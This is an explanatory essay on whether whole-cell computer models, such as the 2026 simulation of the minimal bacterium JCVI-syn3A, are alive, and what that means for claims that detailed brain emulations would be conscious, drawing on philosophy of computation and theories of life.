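# Is a cell modelled in software alive, and what does the answer imply for modelled brains?

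## The question and the two arguments from cells to brains

A whole-cell model is a computer program that represents all the known main processes of one cell together. These include metabolism (the chemical processes by which an organism uses matter and energy from its surroundings to build and maintain itself), gene expression, growth and division. In 2026 such a program simulated the entire life cycle of a very simple bacterium. Few people would call the running program alive. Strong artificial life is the minority position that some computer-generated organisms are literally alive.

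The dispute matters beyond biology because some people think it obvious that a program representing a human brain in comparable detail would be conscious, though no such program exists yet. *Simulated Life*, a short post on Joho the Blog, contains the natural reply to them, which is to ask whether a computer would be alive if it modelled every molecule of a human body. Most readers will want to say no, but then they have to explain why a modelled brain would be conscious if a modelled body would not be alive.

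One can also ask whether a cell "loses its life" on the way into the computer. This wording refers to the model, because the bacteria that the modellers measured go on dividing or die in their dish whatever the program does. The model may well share the order of events in the cell, with DNA replication before division, but it certainly lacks the cell's weight. The question is whether the model is also alive.

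Consciousness is used here in the sense given by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that for a conscious organism "there is something it is like to be that organism". The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes this definition as his baseline in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adding that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably feels like nothing to be a stone. Any experience counts, however dim or unemotional. Seth treats intelligence separately, as what a system can do, so a program that matched a brain at every task still might not be conscious.

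Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. If it is true, a system made of silicon instead of neurons would also be conscious, as long as it really performed that computation.

### Simulating, implementing, instantiating and duplicating

Much of the disagreement about modelled cells and brains comes from four verbs that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Comparing a program that simulates a pocket calculator with one that simulates a water pump helps to distinguish them.

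To *simulate* a system is to compute successive states that stand for its states. In the calculator program, some bits in a laptop's memory stand for the keys and others for the digits on the display. In the pump program, numbers stand for the position of the piston, the pressure and the rate of flow. What the bits and numbers stand for depends on how somebody interprets them. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) make this part of their definition, saying that a machine simulates a target relative to an observer who interprets the machine's variables as, say, temperatures or membrane potentials.

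A physical system *implements* a computation if its states change according to the steps of that computation, and would also do so under inputs that did not occur. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) spells this out for a simple abstract machine with rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that in state S, on input I, the machine moves to state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the machine if there is a mapping f from the system's states, inputs and outputs to those of the machine such that, for every rule, being in a state s with f(s) = S and receiving an input i with f(i) = I reliably causes the system to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

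The words "for every rule" mean that the physical system must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Suppose someone types 7 + 5 into the calculator program and reads off 12. The laptop implements addition only if it would also have shown 13 had the person typed 7 + 6. A video of a calculator showing the same digits in the same order doesn't implement addition, although it matches the one sum that took place. Without this requirement, far too many systems would count as implementing a program. Chalmers was answering the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that his wall implements the WordStar word processor under a suitable interpretation. By Chalmers's count, a machine whose states have a thousand components, with ten possible values each, imposes at least 10^1000 conditions on how the physical system changes. There is no reason to think that a wall meets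 them. Before drawing any conclusion about consciousness, Kanai and Ma also require the groupings of physical states to be causally effective distinctions within the system itself, and not merely an observer's code.

Both programs pass Chalmers's test, but they differ in what they instantiate. The laptop that simulates the pump implements a procedure for solving equations of flow, just as the other laptop implements arithmetic.

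To *instantiate* a thing or property is to be a real instance of it, not only a representation of it. The calculator program really adds, since its 12 is the sum of 7 and 5, but the pump program only represents a flow of water and moves none. Seth's general rule is that a simulation of something is guaranteed to be an instance of it only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is sufficient for adding but not for pumping. The rule applies to one property at a time, since even the calculator program lacks most of what a calculator has, such as rubber keys.

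To *duplicate* a system is to reproduce its relevant physical make-up as well as its organization. A second pump off the same production line duplicates the original. Instantiation often requires much less. A heart instantiates a pump because it moves liquid, even though its material is nothing like a steel pump's. Kanai and Ma complain that people who object to simulated consciousness often overlook this difference. These critics correctly observe that a computer does not duplicate a brain, but they treat this as if it settled whether the computer has the organization that matters.

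Some people resist the calculator example. *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981) is a dialogue among three students, one of whom, Pat, insists that a simulation is only ever a simulation. Sandy, another student, asks whether computers' calculations are then fake too. Pat concedes that they are not exactly fake, since computers get the right answers, but says there is no understanding in them. Sandy replies that calculating does not require feeling what a schoolchild feels while doing a sum, which seems right.

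*Can Calculators Add?* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) raises a more radical doubt. It uses "quus", a function invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which matches addition for numbers below 100 but gives 5 if any number is larger. Nothing about a calculator that cannot handle numbers above 100 settles whether it computes addition or quus, and the post extends the worry to ordinary calculators. Whatever its merits, this doubt applies equally to the plastic calculator and the simulated one. The example requires only that the program adds if the calculator does.

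### The argument from analogy

With these terms in place, the retort about the modelled body can take a stricter form:

1. A modelled cell is not alive.
2. A brain model stands to a brain as a cell model stands to a cell.
3. Therefore a modelled brain is not conscious.

Writers usually support the opening premise with more familiar examples. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out in *Learning from functionalism* (2010, first published in 1992) that a computer can calculate what happens to a bridge under stress without being a bridge. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, asks readers to imagine a computer model of the solar system so good that it predicts every planet's position far into the future. The model still contains no motion, mass or gravity. He concludes that a purely computational organism is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot, and he takes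 the same view of purely computational minds.

As it stands, though, the argument is invalid, as the two programs show. A modelled pump moves no water, but it does not follow that a modelled calculator cannot add, even though each model is related to its original in the same way. A property may carry over to the model in one case and not in the other. The argument needs another premise, that consciousness is like life in the relevant respect, so that whatever prevents the cell model from being alive also prevents the brain model from being conscious. People disagree about this premise. Kanai and Ma reject the direct inference from "simulation" to "not conscious" and ask the objector to identify the structure that the simulation lacks.

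Chalmers denies the missing premise. He grants that any case of digestion implements some computation, since every physical system does. But the workstation on his desk could run the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. He claims that a system does have a mind in virtue of the computation it implements, because mentality is an organizational invariant, a property that any system keeps as long as the pattern of interaction among its parts stays the same. If he is right, implementing the right computation is enough for consciousness, as it is for adding, but not for digestion or pumping, and a lifeless cell model is no evidence about a brain model. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies that cognition is like the heating done by a furnace, a dynamical property whose underlying causal structure a computer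 can simulate without implementing.

### The argument from dependence

A different argument reaches the same conclusion, and people often slide into it halfway through the argument from analogy:

1. Only living things are conscious.
2. A modelled brain is not alive.
3. Therefore a modelled brain is not conscious.

This argument is valid as it stands, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The claim that only living things are conscious is biological naturalism in Seth's sense. It allows for living things that are not conscious, so a biological naturalist can say that a bacterium is alive but has no experience. The idea that life has something to do with mind is much older than computers. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, recalls in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that people once commonly saw life as a bridge between the mental and the physical, as Aristotle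 did with his different kinds of soul. Descartes removed that bridge by giving a mechanistic account of life, which left the relation between mind and matter as the fundamental problem.

An argument about cells can support the premise that a modelled brain is not alive. A brain consists of cells, and if a model of one cell is not alive, it is hard to see how billions of such models would be. But the premise does not depend on this argument, because the computer itself also provides evidence for it. The computer takes in electricity and puts out numbers, and it does not build or repair itself from any material.

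### How each argument can fail without the other

Harnad shows that one can deny consciousness to programs without making life a condition of it. He would extend human rights to a robot that can talk and interact with objects in every way a person can, even if its materials and inner workings differ radically from ours. He remarks that so far only living creatures seem to have minds, but he does not make life a requirement. He does rule out a mind that consists of symbol manipulation alone. Consciousness might also depend on electromagnetic fields of a certain kind, one of the possibilities that Kanai and Ma list. A digital brain model might then lack consciousness for the same sort of reason that the pump program moves no water, while a lifeless device with the right fields would be conscious. In that case, the argument from analogy could be sound, once someone had supplied its missing premise,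 even though "Only living things are conscious" would be false.

Suppose instead that cells and brains are very different, because a cell's life is chemical while nearly everything a brain does is computational. Seth allows something similar for intelligence. He thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as the real thing, because intelligence is broadly about doing. On this supposition, a modelled brain would remember and plan as genuinely as the calculator program adds, and the comparison with the cell would be weak. The argument from dependence would be unaffected, because if consciousness requires life and the modelled brain is not alive, it would not be conscious however well it planned.

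If computational functionalism is true, both arguments fail, because a sufficiently faithful brain model would be conscious. Either the analogy between the modelled cell and the modelled brain doesn't hold, or the modelled cell is alive. The argument from dependence would also have a false premise, since either some conscious things are not alive or the modelled brain is alive.

The comparison can also run in the opposite direction. Someone who holds that a perfect cell model is alive already accepts that a program can have a property most people tie to wet chemistry, and so has a reason to expect that a perfect brain model would be conscious. On this view, the argument from analogy loses its first premise. The argument from dependence is also weaker, because a brain model that contains living cells is plausibly alive.

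Still, this is a reason, not a proof. Harnad argued in 1993 that, given a true and complete physical description of a living thing, nobody could sensibly ask whether it is really alive or only looks and behaves as if it were. But given such a description of a thing with a mind, one could wonder forever whether it really has one. Someone could therefore be convinced that the modelled cell meets every condition for life and remain quite unsure about the modelled brain. The retort about the modelled body has a similar limit. People who expect a brain model to be conscious do not have to call a modelled body alive, since they may agree with Chalmers about digestion. They must call the modelled brain alive only if they also believe that nothing lifeless can be conscious.

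## What software models of cells and brains compute

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) describe the first computer model of an entire organism in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*. The organism is *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with 525 genes that lives in the human urogenital tract. The team divided the cell's processes into 28 modules, among them metabolism, DNA repair and protein folding, and modelled each with mathematics suited to what biologists knew about it. The program advanced in one-second steps, and at each step every module used the cell's current state to calculate its contribution to the next state. In a real cell these processes run at the same time and affect one another continuously, so the method assumes that they are nearly independent for up to a second. Markus Covert, who led the project, admits in Scientific American's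 *Scientists Successfully Model a Living Cell with Software* that his team had no theoretical proof that this would work.

Finding values for the parameters was harder. Karr and colleagues took more than 1,900 of them from over 900 publications, and the published figures were not always consistent. For example, the measured DNA content of a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome. Where measurements were missing, the team made educated guesses or used results from very different bacteria such as *E. coli*. For months the modelled cell failed to divide or behaved erratically, and at one stage it made little besides the amino acid alanine. Eventually it divided about every nine hours, as the real bacterium does. The team then disabled each of the 525 genes in turn, in over 3,000 simulations, and found that 284 were essential.

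### The 2026 model of a minimal bacterium

The organism in the 2026 model, JCVI-syn3A, is simpler still. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California synthesized the genome of a related bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, and removed genes that the cell did not need in the laboratory. The resulting cell has 493 genes, measures less than a thousandth of a millimetre across and divides about every 105 minutes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulate its complete cell cycle in three dimensions, from a newborn cell to two daughters.

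The team combined several methods because chance matters a great deal for some molecules in a cell and hardly at all for others. Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* describes which method handles which process. The program uses ordinary differential equations for metabolism, which give the rate at which each concentration changes. These equations suit metabolism because small molecules such as glucose are so numerous that random fluctuations largely cancel out. Most genes exist in only one or two copies, so it makes a difference when a cell happens to transcribe one into RNA. The program therefore draws random numbers to decide when each transcription event occurs.

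Position also matters for translation, in which ribosomes build proteins from RNA copies of genes, and for the breakdown of those copies. The program divides the cell into a grid of cubes 10 nanometres wide. Molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes and react only with molecules in the same cube. The chromosome is modelled separately as a chain of beads that jostle like particles in a liquid. Each bead represents ten base pairs of DNA. The methods exchange results as the simulation runs. For instance, if metabolism produces too few building blocks of DNA, chromosome copying slows down.

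Much of what goes into the model comes from other organisms. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version with over 7,200 reactions. For most reactions in the cell, the only measured rates came from related species. The starting concentrations of small molecules were largely *E. coli* values, scaled to fit. The positions of the ribosomes did come from JCVI-syn3A itself, through three-dimensional electron microscopy of frozen cells. But biologists did not know clearly what 87 of its 452 protein-coding genes do. The modellers assumed that uncharacterized proteins performed some of the reactions the cell seemed to need.

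Over 50 simulated cells, the 2026 model's cell cycle nevertheless averaged within about two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. In a representative run described in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026), the cell begins to copy its DNA at 5 minutes and finishes by 50, its volume has doubled by 65 minutes, and its surface area has doubled by 105. During the last 40 minutes, the cell makes the extra membrane it needs to finish dividing. A sphere with a radius of 252 nanometres holds as much as two spheres with a radius of 200, but the two smaller spheres need about 26 percent more membrane.

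The simulations also agree fairly well with DNA sequencing. In a growing population, many cells are partway through copying their chromosome, so the population has more copies of the place where copying starts than of the place where it ends. The ratio is 1.28 in the simulations and about 1.2 in the sequencing data.

These results are good, but not all of them are blind predictions. Fluorescence images of real cells constrained the growth of the modelled membrane. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that measurements of DNA replication and of the symmetry of division were used both to guide the simulations and to validate them. When the same data guide and validate a model, a match is weaker evidence that the model has the mechanism right.

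The simulation also runs about 80 times slower than the bacterium, taking up to six days per cycle on two graphics processors, one of them reserved for the chromosome. Simulating the 50 cells took about 15,000 processor hours, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026).

The model still leaves out a good deal. It doesn't represent individual atoms, because it averages over the motion within and around each molecule, and it omits some interactions between molecules. It also has no polysomes, groups of ribosomes reading the same piece of RNA at once, so it produces slightly too little of some proteins, particularly large ones.

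The separation of the two copies of the chromosome was a larger gap. Nobody knows exactly how JCVI-syn3A achieves it, and the modellers pushed the copies apart with an invented force of about 12 piconewtons. In their follow-up, Maytin and colleagues tested whether the copies would separate without this force. SMC complexes, proteins that pull DNA into loops, probably drive the separation in the cell. The researchers calculated "loop coverage", roughly the fraction of the chromosome in loops, by multiplying the number of complexes by their speed along the DNA and the time they stay attached, then dividing by the length of the chromosome. The copies generally separated when loop coverage exceeded 1, though one simulation succeeded at 0.92 and another failed at 1.29.

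The new simulations no longer needed the invented force, but they had other artificial features. Simple growth curves replaced metabolism, and the modelled DNA kept collapsing into a compact mass, which does not happen in real cells. To prevent this, the team repeatedly swelled the strand to three times its normal thickness and let it relax. They suggest the swelling may make up for electrical repulsion, which the model lacks.

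### One step of a simulated reaction

It helps to look at a single event in such a program. Lattice Microbes, the software behind the spatial simulations of 2022, picks reaction events by a method named after the physicist Daniel Gillespie, as *Spatially resolved reaction–diffusion modeling reveals effects of intracellular spatial heterogeneity* explains. Suppose that a well-mixed volume contains 1,000 molecules of one kind and that each breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per second. The total rate is

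a = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 per second,

so on average the next breakdown is a tenth of a second away. The actual wait varies at random, and the probability that nothing happens for a time t is e^(−at). The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and finds the t for which e^(−at) equals u:

t = −ln(u)/a.

If u is 0.5, then t is 0.693/10, or about 0.069 seconds. The program moves its clock forward by that amount and reduces the count from 1,000 to 999. The total rate is now 9.99 per second, and the procedure starts again. If the next u is 0.2, the next wait is about 0.161 seconds.

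When several reactions are possible, a is the sum of their rates, and another random draw selects which one happens. If the cell also made new molecules of this kind at 30 per second, a would be 40, and about three events in four would raise the count instead of lowering it. A differential equation for the breakdown alone would give 999.31 molecules after 0.069 seconds. A fractional count is harmless for a large pool of glucose, but it makes no sense for an RNA molecule when the cell has only one copy.

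Physically, very little happened in the computer. If it stores the count as an ordinary binary number, four bits changed when 1111101000 became 1111100111. The clock value also changed, and the circuits drew some current and gave off some heat, but no molecule broke down. The same four bits would change if the number counted unsold theatre tickets and one were sold.

When an RNA molecule breaks down in the bacterium, its nucleotides remain, and the cell can build new RNA from them. In the program, the nucleotides reappear only if a separate instruction adds them to the nucleotide count. If a programmer forgot that instruction, matter would vanish from the modelled cell, and nothing in the computer's physics would prevent it.

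A modelled cell's energy supply is separate from the computer's. The modelled cell uses ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, and can run short of it. Thornburg and colleagues simulated 207 cells in 2022, and 33 of them failed because they ran out of a compound needed to break down sugar. The processors kept running at full power when those cells failed, whereas a power cut would halt even a modelled cell with plenty of ATP. Whether this separation matters to being alive depends on the definition of life.

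### Virtual cells that learn from data

Many of the programs that biologists now call virtual cells work differently. *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (Adduri, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example, State, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025. The model takes measurements of how active thousands of genes are in a group of cells, together with a label for an intervention, such as a drug, and predicts how active the genes will be afterwards. The developers trained it on data from more than 100 million cells that had undergone such interventions.

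State does not represent a membrane, ribosomes or a chromosome, and it does not simulate the hours between the drug and the response. Training adjusts its parameters until its predictions fit the data, and these parameters need not correspond to reaction rates. However well it predicts, State is not a whole-cell model by the definition used here.

In 2025, the predictive ability of such models was still in doubt. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested several of them on tasks that included predicting what happens when researchers alter two genes at once. None of the deep-learning models beat the simplest baseline, which added up the effects of altering each gene alone. The Arc Institute runs an annual competition to improve such predictions. Greenwood (2026) reported the latest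 winners, announced in November 2026, in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*, a title that implies the virtual cell does not yet exist.

Better predictions would make these programs more useful to drug developers but wouldn't make them better candidates for life. Someone who thinks a cell's organization is enough for life, whatever the cell is made of, could take the Illinois model seriously as a candidate because it represents parts of the cell interacting step by step. A learned model could give the right answer for every drug without representing any such parts.

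### Brain models

Some models of brains are learned too. Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos, and it could then predict how the neurons would respond to other kinds of images (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). But people who imagine a conscious modelled brain usually have in mind a program that represents each neuron and each connection.

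For an adult fruit fly, a simple program of this sort exists. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) built on a map of the fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons influence each other. Each modelled neuron has two changing quantities, its voltage v and its current input g, which obey the equations

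dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g)/τₘ and dg/dt = −g/τₛ.

Here v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts. The constant τₘ (20 milliseconds) determines how fast the voltage fades, and τₛ (5 milliseconds) determines how fast the input g fades. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and after a short delay it changes g in every neuron it connects to. Each synapse contributes 0.275 millivolts, positive or negative depending on which chemical messenger the sending neuron probably uses. If one neuron contacts another through 40 excitatory synapses, a single firing adds 11 millivolts to the receiver's g. Because the input fades quickly, the receiver's voltage rises by at most about 1.7 millivolts. It must rise by 7 for the receiver to fire, which takes several such inputs close together.

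The model's predictions were surprisingly accurate for such simple neurons. When the researchers activated the modelled neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The researchers also used the model to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts, then tested the predictions by switching on those neurons in living flies with light. More than 90 percent of the predictions they checked were correct. However, these successes concern feeding and grooming, where signals take fairly short routes from the senses to the muscles. The modelled brain is inactive without input, and it does not learn.

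Modellers of the mouse cortex often use more elaborate neurons. Many of their equations go back to Hodgkin and Huxley, who in 1952 described the electrical signals of a squid nerve fibre with four variables: the voltage and three quantities for the state of the channels that let ions through the membrane. A detailed model divides each neuron into many segments, each with its own voltage, so one neuron can have hundreds of variables. *Systematic integration of structural and functional data into multi-scale models of mouse primary visual cortex* (Billeh et al., 2020) describes two versions of a network of about 230,000 neurons, one with detailed neurons and one with neurons reduced to single points, and compares both with recordings from mice.

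The largest detailed simulation of this kind, described in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (Kuriyama et al., 2025), ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It modelled 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took about 32 seconds to compute each second of simulated activity. It mainly demonstrated scale. No complete wiring diagram of a mouse cortex exists, so the modellers filled in most connections from statistics about types of neurons and brain regions, and the result does not reproduce any particular mouse's brain.

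Brain models are often limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is organized around three requirements for an emulation: recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its structure and a working model that combines them. Even a complete map is not enough, because it shows which neurons touch but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

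### How little of a neuron a brain model contains

A neuron is a cell, with a genome, ribosomes and a metabolism. A fly neuron has around 14,000 protein-coding genes, roughly 30 times as many as JCVI-syn3A, but the fly model represents it with two variables. The 2022 model of the bacterium started with more than 77,000 individually placed proteins. The two programs track a broadly similar number of objects, but these are proteins in the bacterium model and whole cells in the fly model.

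A living neuron maintains its resting voltage, and so stays ready to fire, because pumps in its membrane keep pushing sodium out and potassium in. This work uses a large share of the neuron's ATP. If the energy supply stops, the voltage difference runs down and the cell eventually dies. The fly model leaves this work out, and its voltage returns to −52 millivolts because that number is in the equation. Most of the detailed cortex models also leave it out, since they treat the ion concentrations that drive the currents as fixed. Unlike a modelled bacterium, these modelled neurons have no fuel that could run out.

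So the premise that a brain model represents a brain in the way a cell model represents a cell is false of today's models. The cell model represents the processes that keep a cell going, while the brain models represent a small part of what neurons do and leave out the processes that keep them alive. How much this matters depends on what consciousness requires. If consciousness depends only on which neurons fire and when, leaving out metabolism doesn't matter, though the existing models would still need far more accurate connections. If it depends on metabolism, the existing brain models leave out something it requires, and a better model would represent metabolism only in the way the cell model represents ATP.

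The gap also limits the argument from a living cell model to a living brain model. Even if a perfect model of a cell would be alive, the fly model would not contain 125,000 living cells, because it contains no whole-cell models. Giving each of its neurons a model as detailed as the one of JCVI-syn3A would take about 250,000 graphics processors at the Illinois rate of two per cell, and simulating one day would take nearly three months. This is a considerable underestimate, since a fly neuron is much larger and more complicated than the simplest bacterium biologists could make.

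## Whether a modelled cell meets the definitions of life

People can tell that a dividing bacterium is alive without defining life. All known organisms share a biochemistry of DNA, RNA and protein, which biologists can study without agreeing on what life is. A program has no biochemistry, so deciding whether it is alive requires a theory about which features of living things matter. *Evolutionary Systems and Biologically Inspired Computing* (2024), a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, makes this point about artificial life in general. Several such theories compete, and the Illinois model of JCVI-syn3A fits some of them better than others.

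### Metabolism

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, a thing metabolizes if it depends on energy to exist and persist. Supporters of strong artificial life, such as Tom Ray, whose program Tierra contains strings of code that copy themselves and evolve, point out that software meets this condition. If someone unplugs the computers, everything in the virtual world is gone. The condition is so weak, however, that a screensaver also meets it.

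In the second sense, each living thing has its own finite supply of energy, uses it for what it does, and dies when it can no longer replace it. Around 1950 Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, that stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. Robots like these would qualify. A program that lowers a number called "energy" whenever a modelled animal runs would not qualify, because the number is not a store of energy.

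The third sense is the one biologists usually mean. An organism uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body, as well as to act. It also budgets its energy by converting energy from outside into a chemical currency such as ATP, storing some of it, releasing it when needed and getting rid of the waste. Boden concludes that no software metabolizes in this sense, however much chemistry it represents. Her main example is *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose main designer regarded its inhabitants as primitive forms of life. They had 255 modelled chemicals and a modelled glucose metabolism, but contained no actual glucose.

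The energy budget also gives a way to test the modelled bacterium, whose fuel can run out while the computer still has power. A power cut would stop the run without using up the bacterium's sugar or ATP, and if the computer had saved their values, the run could resume from the same point. When a real bacterium splits ATP, the energy released drives another reaction, but the program only subtracts one from its ATP count, which powers nothing and uses about as much electricity as adding one would.

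A programmer could connect the two supplies by adding an instruction that switches off the computer when the ATP count reaches zero. The modelled cell would still fail in the third sense, because the electricity would not go into building a body. The closest thing to bodily maintenance in a computer is probably the upkeep of its memory. The charges that store the numbers leak away, and circuits restore them many times a second. But these circuits do the same for any data, and the modelled cell does none of the work.

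Boden considers the objection that metabolism may be a peculiarity of life on Earth and not essential to life. She replies that advances in biology have only strengthened the ordinary belief that life requires metabolism, and that nobody would weaken the requirement without already believing that life is an abstract pattern. Supporters of strong artificial life could answer that she assumes the opposite, since the third sense of metabolism explicitly mentions matter. Still, she has a good reason for including matter. A real body is always decaying, and much of what a cell does, such as repairing its DNA, makes sense as a response to decay. A modelled cell's parts wear out only if somebody has written a rule for it.

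### Autopoiesis and its computer models

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. *Patterns of Life* (Varela 1997) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce and destroy components. The components must continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and they must make the system a distinct unit in the domain where they exist. In a bacterium, for example, enzymes make lipids, which form a membrane that keeps the enzymes close enough together to make more lipids. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than the factory itself. The definition leaves out reproduction because a thing must exist as a unit before it can reproduce.

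In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) presented a computer model as a minimal example of an autopoietic system. Particles of substrate and a few of catalyst move at random on a grid. The catalyst turns substrate into links, which can join into chains, and sometimes a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring but the catalyst cannot, so the catalyst stays inside and keeps making links. When a link in the ring decays, a loose link can drift into the gap and repair it.

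The model was hard to reproduce. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies in the published account of the algorithm. When McMullin and Varela (1997) built a new version, they discovered that the repair depended on a rule missing from the 1974 paper. The rule keeps loose links near a chain from bonding with one another, so they remain free to fill gaps. McMullin and Varela found the rule only by studying unpublished code for an early version of the model.

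McMullin later decided that even the rebuilt model was not properly autopoietic. In *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (2000), he characterizes autopoiesis roughly as a network of reactions that produces its own catalysts and whatever confines it to one place. His informal test is whether such a system could keep itself separate from an identical system next to it. None of the artificial systems he reviewed qualified.

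His doctoral student von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, reached the same verdict on the original model for different reasons. Maturana and Varela require autopoiesis to be uninterrupted, but when the ring breaks there is no longer a bounded unit, so closing the gap creates a new cell rather than repairing the old one. Also, nothing in the model produces the catalyst. The 1974 paper allowed for necessary permanent components that the system doesn't produce, and von Kamp suspects this exception was meant for the catalyst. He wrote an extended version in which catalysts make more catalysts and the membrane grows without breaking. Its cells also divide, and he counts them as autopoietic.

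Maturana and Varela would not have considered a modelled cell alive, because they required autopoiesis in physical space. Boden reports that neither they nor Milan Zeleny, who developed their computer model further, regarded it as living. Varela wrote in 1997 that simulations can only be "a help, not a reconstitution". He and Maturana did accept that people could create life from chemicals.

But Varela also wants a definition that doesn't depend on what a living thing is made of. If the material doesn't matter, it is not obvious why a living thing must exist in physical space. Without that requirement, the concept of autopoiesis applies very widely. For example, *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* uses it to examine a "glider", a pattern of five squares that moves across a grid in a simple mathematical game.

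The computer scientist Alan Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, defends the physical requirement. He argues that physical connections hold an organism's parts together, whereas rules for interpreting code hold a program together. Someone can move a program to different memory locations without changing its organization. Dorin goes too far when he adds that a program's components have no causal connection with one another. On Chalmers's account of implementation, the computer's physical states must cause one another in the pattern that the program specifies. But Dorin is right about space, since two lipids that touch in the modelled membrane may be stored as numbers at opposite ends of a memory chip, and the modelled membrane does not enclose any part of the computer.

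If a cell need not exist in physical space to be autopoietic, the modelled bacterium does fairly well on the six-step test that Whitaker's *Autopoiesis Checklist* (2001) takes from the 1974 paper. The modelled cell has a boundary and parts, and the properties of the parts determine how they interact. It also makes its own lipids and proteins, including proteins that act as catalysts, which the original 1974 model could not do. The difficult step requires the parts of the boundary to form it through their own interactions. In the Illinois model, images of real cells constrained how the membrane grew, so the modelled lipids were not solely responsible for its shape. A better model could fix this. But passing the test would show only that the cell is autopoietic "in the space in which its components exist", and the modelled lipids exist only in the modelled space.

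### Rosen's claim that organisms are not computable

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a stronger claim. Boden thinks that a simulated metabolism would not be alive, but Rosen held that no computation could fully model an organism in the first place. His argument concerns what he called (M,R) systems, for metabolism and repair. Let f be the metabolism that turns raw materials a into products b. The enzymes that carry out f wear out, so the cell needs a process Φ that uses b to renew f. Whatever carries out Φ wears out too, so the cell also needs a process β that renews Φ:

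f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f, β(f) = Φ.

This could require an endless series of repairers. Rosen avoided that by showing that, under certain conditions, the products b can themselves perform β's function. Everything that makes something in the system is then itself made by the system. He called this closure to efficient cause, using Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about. A car lacks this closure because outside mechanics and factories make its spare parts.

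Rosen thought that a computer could not reproduce this closure. To compute f, it would need a specification of f, but f comes from Φ, Φ from β, and β from f, so the computer would have nowhere to start. If he was right, the Illinois model leaves out something essential, no matter how well it predicts the cell cycle. Computer models of autopoiesis may have the same limitation, since Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis (2003), in *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems*, argue that autopoiesis and Rosen's theory have a deep conceptual link.

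However, computers can handle some definitions that refer to themselves. The rule n! = n × (n−1)! defines factorials in terms of factorials, and a computer can use it because the chain ends at 0! = 1. A cell also has a starting point, because it inherits working enzymes and ribosomes from its mother cell. Rosen's equations are circular only because they leave out time. The proteins a cell has at one moment make the proteins it will have later, and a program can follow this process step by step from the initial counts of molecules.

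Rosen's argument that living systems are uncomputable assumes that they do not change over time and do not depend on their material. Enactivists, who think that cognition grows out of an organism's activity in its environment, sometimes rely on this argument. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, maintains that they should accept neither assumption. He proposes a simple change to how Rosen's systems are parametrized, so that the argument no longer applies to them.

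*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives Rosen's worry more credit, arguing that conventional mathematical and computational methods have difficulty representing systems that refer to and modify themselves without running into paradox. But its suggested remedies include self-modifying algorithms and domain theory, a branch of mathematics that can define a self-referential object as the limit of better and better approximations. This suggests that modelling such systems is difficult but possible.

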